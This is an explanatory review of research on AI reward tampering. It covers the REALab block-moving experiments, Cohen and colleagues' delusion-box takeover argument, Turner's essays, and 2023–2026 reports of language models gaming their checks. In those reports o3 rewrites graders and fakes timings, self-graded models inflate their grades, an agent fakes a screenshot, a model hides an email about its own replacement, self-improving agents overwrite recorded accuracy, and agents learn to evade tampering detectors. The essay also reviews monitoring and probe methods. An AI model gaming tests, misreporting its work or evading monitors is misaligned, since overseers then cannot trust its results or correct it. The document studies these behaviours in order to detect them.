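| From the rating of a separately chosen action | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

In the upper row, tampering looks better than working by 9 points. In the lower row, both readings are inflated by the same amount, so working is still better by 1 point, as it should be.

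The general proof concerns the average change to the agent's neural network after a rating. Let g(k) be the direction in which to change the network's settings to make action k more likely. The training method multiplies this direction by the rating, and the average change is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)]

The agent chooses a and k independently, so c can be averaged separately from g(k). The average of g(k) is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. That leaves only the first term, which is the change that honest ratings would have produced.

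Uesato and colleagues then trained agents on the apple task. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The table includes an agent whose reward came through a protected channel, so it had nothing to gain by moving the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
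| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and chooses the one with the highest estimate, while a policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Decoupling reduced tampering under both methods. With policy gradients, the rate fell to 6%, the same as for the agent with the protected reward, which presumably tampered only by accident. But most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from using approval, because an agent that maximises only its next rating has no reason to walk across the room to reach a block.

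Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering and penalised the agent by ending the episode whenever the network put the probability of tampering above 50%. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval can also fail when an action is what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing", meaning that it raises the rating specifically for that action, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good. In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, tampering's average reading is 10p, compared with 1 for working. At p = 0.5, tampering averages 5 and wins. At p = 0.05, it averages 0.5 and loses, so further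 training makes it rarer still. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the method might work in such cases if the agent seldom tampers at the start, but they did not prove it.

The experiment also required an accurate supervisor. The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task with a protected reward, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. A person could not provide that many ratings, and might struggle to rate an action without ever seeing its results.

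The tomato and apple experiments show that ordinary trial-and-error learning finds a delusion box that is easy to reach. They do not show whether a trained agent would look for a new one, because an agent that has learned to carry two particular blocks may have learned nothing about where rewards come from.

### Is the reward the world or the reading?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a delusion box. Unlike Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent, which values its reward reading by definition, Cohen and colleagues' agent starts by treating rewards as evidence about its goal. They argue that it could still end up pursuing the reading.

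Michael Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- Distal hypothesis: the reward is the number on the box.
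- Proximal hypothesis: the reward is the number the camera sees.

Both hypotheses fit the agent's past observations equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal one predicts 1, and the agent receives 1. No such experiment can support the distal hypothesis, because the reward always arrives through the camera. After the test, the best way for the agent to get reward is to control what the camera sees.

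In the interview, Cohen divided the argument into five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | A simple agent may do a narrow task well without considering the question |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information | Designers can deliberately build an agent that does not |
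| It does not consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible from the start | In a simple setting such as chess, the distal hypothesis is much simpler |
| Testing the hypotheses is cheap | The agent may have few actions available |
| The agent is able to secure control of its reward | People or physical obstacles may prevent it |

A small calculation makes the second assumption precise. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the reading would earn 1, and running a test means giving up one unit of reward. An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1% and plans 1,000 steps ahead expects to gain 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 from the test, more than the one unit it gives up, so it should run the test. If the probability is one in a billion and the agent plans five steps ahead, the expected gain is only two billionths. Cohen thought normal progress in reinforcement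 learning would lead to agents that reason this way, although he had designed one that does not.

Much of the argument depends on the third assumption, because an agent that never seriously considers the proximal hypothesis has nothing to test. For a chess program, "I get a reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game. But an agent that does complicated work in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

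Designers might try to make the proximal hypothesis more complex. During training, they could hold up false numbers and press a button to tell the agent that these do not count. Cohen replied that the agent could then hypothesise that the reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button, which fits the evidence just as well but takes slightly longer to describe. If each exception added ten bits to the description, an agent that prefers short programs, as AIXI does, would consider the hypothesis about 1,000 times less probable each time. Cohen thought enough exceptions might lead an agent to ignore the proximal hypothesis, and said he would be interested to see people investigate such methods.

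After the test, the agent would have reason to stop anyone from removing the paper or switching it off. Cohen said that if an agent could raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10^(−6) to 1 − 10^(−7), it would. The gain is only nine in ten million, but nothing else counts towards its goal. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI Could Present a Serious Danger to Humans*, the research paper concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying one would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

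This conclusion holds only if the agent, besides preferring the reading, plans very far ahead, cares about tiny improvements in probability, and is powerful enough to overcome resistance. Cohen and colleagues discuss designs that would avoid the problem, including agents that plan only a short way ahead and agents that imitate people, though they have concerns about each. The REALab results offer some support for both designs, although the short-sighted agent still tampered when a block was within reach.

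The first assumption includes an unstated premise, that the agent chooses its actions to obtain whatever it concludes the reward is. Cohen and colleagues' argument needs this premise because an agent may form excellent hypotheses about the origin of its reward without wanting the reward.

### Reward as a way of forming habits

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, had disputed that premise earlier in 2022 in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Turner argued that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and need not become the agent's goal. In a policy-gradient method, the reward r for taking action a affects the network only through the training update:

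change in the network's settings = learning rate × r × g(a)

As before, g(a) is the direction in which changing the network's settings makes the action more likely, and the reward determines how far the settings move in that direction. The network does not have to calculate or even represent a reward when it later chooses an action.

Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever the robot succeeds, and each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot later learns that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to do so. If it now cares about tidy floors, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying. This is Omohundro's argument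 about preserving goals, applied to a goal acquired in training.

Theorems show that certain learning methods will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replied that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If their conclusion held for people, they would be driven to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug they had never tried.

Turner disputed a related argument, that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for high reward. He pointed out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not generally make this their goal. Training also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as much as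 seeking reward.

Turner stated some of the objection's limits in the essay. He agreed that AIXI, which does maximise reward, would take control of its reward channel, but he did not think AIXI resembled any system that people would train. He also accepted that a robot that happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again. He advised keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand the consequences.

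The tomato-watering agents fall under this second exception because they found the bucket while exploring, so their behaviour fits either side's account. To distinguish a habit from a goal, researchers could disable the bucket after training and let the agent know. An agent that planned to obtain high readings would go back to the plants, while an agent with a habit would keep walking to the bucket until further training changed it.

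In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay was about policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world. Of Leike and colleagues' two programs, A2C fits this description better than Rainbow. Rainbow estimates the future reward from each move and picks the move with the highest estimate, so in a limited sense it chooses actions for their reward. But it learns these estimates from experience, and it could not foresee that an unfamiliar bucket would be rewarding.

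The delusion-box argument applies directly to agents that plan how to get the inputs they value, but whether it applies to a trained network depends on what the network has learned to pursue.

### Would people enter the machine?

People also learn partly from rewards in the brain. Turner thinks they usually don't seek out those rewards directly, because they have come to care about other things, such as dogs. Philosophers had been asking a similar question since 1974, when Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The machine would give people any experiences they wanted, and while inside they would believe everything was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because he thought they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, a reward maximiser would enter the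 machine, while an agent that values the true state of the world would not.

Later surveys suggest that people sometimes refuse for reasons other than caring about reality. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could either stay or return to their real lives. Their answers depended on what he told them about those lives.

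| Real life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| No details given | 46% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared above all about living in reality, few would stay in the machine even to avoid prison, and if they cared only about pleasant experiences, most would presumably leave it for Monaco. De Brigard attributed their choices to status quo bias, a preference for the life one already has. This bias favours reality in Nozick's version and the machine in De Brigard's.

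Dan Weijers tested the explanation further in 2014. When he presented a scenario like Nozick's, 84% of participants refused the machine. In another version, participants advised a stranger on whether to choose a machine or reality. The stranger had unknowingly spent half his life in each, and most of his enjoyable experiences had been in the machine. Participants were almost evenly divided when neither option was the status quo and their own lives were not at stake.

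These answers cannot predict what a reward-maximising agent would do, because its utility function already determines that. They also do not show that a trained network would share people's attachment to their present lives, because the participants were only imagining the choice and a network lacks the evolutionary history of human brains.

The surveys bear more directly on Turner's question, since they suggest that a creature that learns from reward can end up wanting several things at once. Turner accepts that people value pleasure. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

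### Replies up to 2026

Turner's critics mostly object that his argument covers too few systems. According to *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target*, the writer Gwern maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that searches through possible futures and picks the one with the most predicted reward. If its model includes the button, the search can find a plan to press it even if the agent has never done so. Turner suggested in a footnote to his essay that the important factor is probably how much of an agent's computation while acting is spent on such a search. If so, the dispute is partly about how future agents will work.

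Cohen answered in the Hear This Idea interview that a general agent has to keep discovering what earns reward. He imagined one that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it could not rely on fixed habits and would have to work out quickly what earns reward in each new game, then pursue it. Even if designers found this player by trial and error instead of programming it to plan, it would have to reason about its reward as it played.

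The example does not quite settle the matter, because a person might use the score to find out what a game is about and still have no interest in a score obtained by cheating. This player would do as well in training as one that wanted only the score. The two would behave differently only once cheating became possible, so success in the games is not enough to show which kind of player training has produced.

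In a later essay, Turner separates two behaviours that people call reward hacking. One is finding an unintended solution to a task, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function. His original claim was only about the second. He thinks the cheating seen in language models is almost entirely the first, and cites an experiment in which a model almost never altered its reward function.

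Turner also withdraws his 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before an agent knew what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. They may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and may act it out. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

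Turner specifies what would prove this prediction wrong. A system would have to choose a higher reward signal over task completion more than 70% of the time, across a wide range of tasks, by trying to influence the signal itself. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or examples that encouraged it. A further prediction concerns the cause and would require evidence that the behaviour did not come from imitating what the system had read about AI.

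The ordinary reward agent in REALab comes close to the first standard. It tampered in 78% of episodes after standard training, without having read anything. But it used the same kind of blocks it had trained with. Turner's test requires an agent that seeks the signal across many different tasks, which would be evidence of a goal and not just a habit.

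## Language models that can influence how they are scored (2023 to 2026)

In the REALab simulation, the agent's reward passed through two blocks that the agent could pick up and carry away. Language models are often trained in a similar setup. Developers give a model a coding task on a simulated computer and reward it if its program passes a set of tests. The same computer may hold the tests, the clock that times the program and the file that records the score, and a model that can edit files may be able to change all of them.

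Most cheating in such environments exploits tests that work as designed but reward the wrong thing. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models write the expected test results straight into their programs or copy a reference solution. Some call a tool because the task requires it, then ignore what it returns. The survey attributes this to sparse feedback and brittle tests, which cannot cover every way of passing them. Altering the test, the clock or the record would go further and count as reward tampering.

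A model can also influence its score by grading itself. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers, and developers use the criticism to produce training data.

### A model that grades its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the extreme case, in which the grade a model gives itself is its reward. They began with a lemma about any agent whose reward depends on its observations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One manipulating action always brings a reward of 1 and is available at every step, while honest work brings at most r on average, with r less than 1. If γ is the discount on each later step, then:

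value of manipulating at every step = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

value of one step of honest work, then the best possible future ≤ r + γ/(1 − γ)

Manipulating is therefore better by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount. If γ is 0.9 and r is 0.2, manipulating yields a total of 10, and working honestly for even one step lowers that total to at most 9.2.

This is close to Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward-maximising agent, except that here there is no doubt that the box exists. The lemma also leaves out any drawback or risk of manipulation, which could make honest play the better choice in the earlier chess examples.

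In the experiment, the model wrote an answer. In two of the three conditions, it then wrote a grade between 0 and 1 for that answer.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What the reward is |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside grade |
| Honest | Yes | An outside grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Africa and Ting used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise a news article in one sentence. Each training run used a policy-gradient method and lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples.

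On summarisation with Llama, reward and accuracy both ended at about 0.20 in the control condition. When the reward was the model's own grade, it rose to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, grade inflation was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and about 0.55 when training ignored the self-grade.

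The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the self-grade counted. The extra inflation of 0.37 therefore comes from the reward, not from asking a model to grade itself. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence. Some of that 0.55 may come from the outside grade, ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, so a model that gives itself 0.7 for such a summary is not necessarily overconfident.

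Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models turn to manipulation sooner when a task is ambiguous. However, inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, so a model with an accuracy of 0.80 can inflate its grade by at most 0.20, while one with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate it by up to 0.95. The experiment does not separate a task's ambiguity from its difficulty.

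Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. This fits the lemma, which predicts high grades but not bad answers. When the self-grade is the reward, a correct answer and nonsense receive the same reward if the model gives both a grade of 1, so training does not push the answers to become better or worse.

This design lets the model influence its reward directly. Ring and Orseau's agent has to infer that a delusion box exists, and the REALab agent has to walk across a room, but Llama only has to write a higher number where the researchers have asked for one. Ordinary training is enough to produce inflated grades, whether or not the model wants reward, because whenever the model happens to write a high grade, the update makes high grades more likely. Africa and Ting acknowledge that their manipulation is structurally simple and their models small. They also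 warn that removing the self-grade from the reward might not stop a more capable model from inflating its grades, since it could do so to influence whether people deploy it.

### Models that find the controls themselves

In other tests, the model influenced its score without being given a way to do so. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved on programming and AI-research tasks set by METR, an independent evaluator. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it wrote one that found and returned the correct answer the grader had already calculated, and that interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time. In other tasks, o3 changed the grader's comparison so that any answer would match, or replaced the grader with a version that always reported success.

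These are clear cases of reward tampering, except that o3 received no reward in METR's tests. METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what the model learned in training, where similar tasks carried a reward.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. In HCAST, a large collection of tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. In RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI-research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies about 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of cheating. They may also have been harder than the HCAST tasks, and METR ran them with different supporting software. In BlueDot's small replication of one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all ten runs.

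Older programs that exploited their scores had no concept of what their designers wanted. The agent in the tomato garden could not have known that the bucket was a trick. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. It did not recognise every case, and on some other tasks it reliably answered that its behaviour was acceptable.

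On one task, METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended. These instructions had almost no effect, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. The people who had attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one comparable case among them.

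### Why reasoning models do it more

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In all four pairs of open models, the later model did this more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Much of the training used coding problems, so the models may have carried over habits that earned rewards there. But some of the earlier models were too weak to make progress in the harder settings, so part of the increase reflects greater ability.

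Two of the settings resemble a delusion box whose input comes from a person. In one, the model works in customer service and must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It can protect its rating by leaving out the link when a customer is angry. If it left out the link for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues would record a gaming rate of 30% − 10% = 20%.

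In the other setting, the model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. One message recommends replacing the model with a better email assistant. The researchers measured how much more often the model hid this message than a similar one about replacing a different assistant. In both settings, they counted negative differences as zero, so chance variation alone would produce a slightly positive rate. A model might also have other reasons not to ask an angry customer for a rating.

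Among the leading models tested, Grok 4 gamed its instructions most and two Claude models least. Letting a model decline an impossible task, or forbidding it to exploit a particular feature of the setting, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. METR's general instructions had hardly affected o3, so a specific prohibition may work better than a general one. However, developers can write specific prohibitions only for loopholes they have already found.

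*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, which converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text, offers more direct evidence about training. Before reinforcement learning, small Qwen models did badly in a simulated boat race on both the visible reward and a hidden score that measured progress round the course. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned a visible reward of about 22 by moving back and forth over a single square, while their hidden score ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. They could navigate the map well enough to find a reward quickly, but then stopped exploring for a better one. Rewarding individual steps more precisely did not help in the two other worlds where the researchers tried it.

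### Altered timers, graders and records in 2026

Newer models have continued to find such methods. According to an online summary titled *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a training program appear faster by moving the slow work outside the part that the grader timed. The timer worked correctly, but its reading no longer measured what the developers wanted to know. In a forecasting task, also described in the summary, Mythos Preview found the test data the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them.

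In the system card for the same model, published in April 2026, Anthropic describes a test with impossible tasks, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. The model should report the problem, but it may instead write the missing email and forward that. Mythos Preview did this kind of thing much less often than two earlier Claude models, so newer models do not always do it more. Instructions against it also worked better on Mythos Preview.

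METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks or deceived their operators, and cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks. One agent produced a fake screenshot of a web application as proof that it had finished the work. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a question and widened its stated margin of error so its result would not look suspiciously precise. METR (2026) drew the incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. The incidents show what agents can do but not how often they do it, because nobody counted the occasions on which nothing happened.

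The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat in tests of hacking skills. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counts any action outside a task's permitted scope as cheating, so these figures include shortcuts that don't tamper with the scoring.

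### Tampering that later versions inherit

An agent that rewrites its own software can make a false score permanent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studied systems that repeatedly edit their "harness", the code that runs a language model, tests each new version, records the results and chooses which version to keep. In one example, a large edit was mostly harmless, but two of its lines replaced the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saved it.

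Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check the published records of five systems. Four of them rewrite their own harness, while the fifth, ScientistOne, edits only the files and settings it works with. The last column shows the average number of suspect changes that the final best agent had inherited.

| System | Iterations with at least one suspect change | Suspect changes in the final best agent |
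|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some changes from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. A change that raises the recorded score makes a version more likely to survive, and its descendants inherit the change, so this can happen without any plan to deceive.

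The rates are uncertain. In a test with known answers, Luna found about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits of that kind, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937^10, or about 48%. Wang and colleagues' categories also cover missing records and access to forbidden files as well as false scores, and the labels describe what a change does without implying that the model intended it.

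### When the sensors deceive people

An agent that falsifies its inputs can also deceive a person who relies on them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions leading to pleasing pictures. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras to show happy people whatever was really happening. A person watching the screen could not tell that the picture was false, but the model might contain information about the tampering. The problem is how to get that information out of the model.

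*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests for detecting when an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. One of its four datasets consists of short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a simulated vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check for the diamond by its shine, hardness and name. Sometimes the diamond disappears but all three checks still pass, because a hard rock has replaced it and the program has altered the shine and name checks.

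The examples come in two groups. In the trusted group, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted group, 40% of the examples have three positive measurements and a diamond, while 10% have three positive measurements and no diamond. So when all three measurements in this group are positive, they are wrong 20% of the time (10/(40 + 10)). The detector gets no labels showing which untrusted examples have false measurements, since a real overseer would not know either.

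A simple method is to train a detector on the trusted examples and hope it also works on the others. But in the trusted group, "the diamond is present" and "all measurements are positive" are always true together, so the detector may learn to detect positive measurements instead of the diamond. Cohen and colleagues' agent faces the same ambiguity about its reward.

Roger and colleagues tried several ways to get around this, starting from a language model that had learned to predict the measurements. One method uses examples in which the measurements disagree, since something like tampering must have happened there. The researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise these examples from the model's internal activity, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree. Another method removes the part of the internal activity that indicates all measurements are positive,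 then trains a probe on what remains.

They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a random real diamond above a random fake one, where guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond programs, four new methods did better than the simple ones. On stories about an AI that might forge its company's bank records, the probes did better than the simple methods but remained far below a detector trained on the true answers. On the most realistic task, deciding whether a computer program was correct or merely passed its tests, the simple methods did better than the new ones.

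The method based on disagreement depends on tampering sometimes failing. A delusion box would defeat it, because a capable agent could make all the measurements agree. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering into their examples, so they did not test detection against a model trying to avoid it.

### How well detection works now

By 2026, researchers could check a model's actions, its written reasoning or its internal activity, and each worked under some conditions.

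Wang and colleagues tested how well language models find tampering in large software changes. They inserted edits in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. The best models found about 85% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. The model with the highest detection rate, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also written the edits, which may have helped it. Models were worse at explaining what was wrong with an edit, and none correctly named the rule an edit had broken in more than about 61% of cases.

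In 2025, METR had success using written reasoning to detect cheating. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on the private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's queries to o3, and METR read the 15 cases with the highest scores and ten others. The high-scoring cases contained reasoning about cheating, so high scores were reliable, but ten other cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed. In AISI's later tests, models that cheated often did not mention it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

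Detection can also make the problem worse if developers punish what they detect. METR warned that this would teach models to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect, as Uesato and colleagues' block-moving agent had learned to do. It suggested using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar response in 2026. The company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a classifier modified to avoid rewarding evasion. Anthropic later said it was fixing or removing environments that encourage bad behaviour, but that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

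One proposal for internal activity is to ask why a model expects the cameras to show a diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as separating cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, but the model should arrive at it differently. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies this idea by checking how closely a model's behaviour on a new input is connected to its behaviour on trusted examples. On language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, the method scored at least 0.98 on the same scale that Roger and colleagues used. But somebody had planted those backdoors, and a model that works out how to tamper on its own may leave a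 less distinct trace.

Probes can also look for signs that a model knows it is deceiving someone. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes detected a deliberately deceptive model 96% to 100% of the time but missed a model that believed its own story. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for the answer a model recognises as correct, rather than for deception in general. It warns that someone with full access to a model's internal activity can alter it to evade a fixed probe.

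All these internal methods work only if the model contains information about the truth. If an agent has blinded itself, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does, its internal activity may hold no information about whether the diamond is there.

### A false score or a blindfold?

In most of the documented cases, the model falsifies its score but can still see the task. When o3 replaced its grader, it could still read the problem and its own program, and it could state that its plan went against the user's wishes. The agent that widened its margin of error to hide that it had seen the correct answer needed to know that answer to do so. These models resemble Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent, which overwrites its reward reading and leaves its other inputs alone. The self-grading Llama model also received every news article intact, but its training no longer included the outside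 grade, which was the only evidence of whether its summaries were good.

The text version of the tomato garden most resembles the original delusion box, because the bucket changes the map the model sees. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives average results over 50-step episodes for four models with no training on the task.

| Model | Reward from plants that looked watered | Score from plants that were watered |
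|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The first three models evidently spent time under the bucket, where they could no longer see which plants were dry. But the prompt contained only the map, their recent moves and the available moves, with no goal or reward, so they cannot have gone there to increase a reward they never saw. They may have taken the bucket's square for a destination. In another of these worlds, the reasoning version of Qwen3 scored well on safety because it mistook the square that could shut it down for an object to collect.

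Self-improving agents could lose information for longer. If an edit sets every recorded accuracy to 1.0, later versions cannot tell from the record which earlier versions worked. They could still rerun the tests, unless those had been altered too. Wang and colleagues' audit does not show that any agent made such a change to hide evidence from itself.

None of these cases shows a language model becoming blind in the 2011 sense, which means giving up real observations because false ones serve its goal better. The tomato garden could be a better test if researchers told the model its reward and what the bucket does. They could then add a danger that the bucket hides and see whether the model still puts the bucket on.
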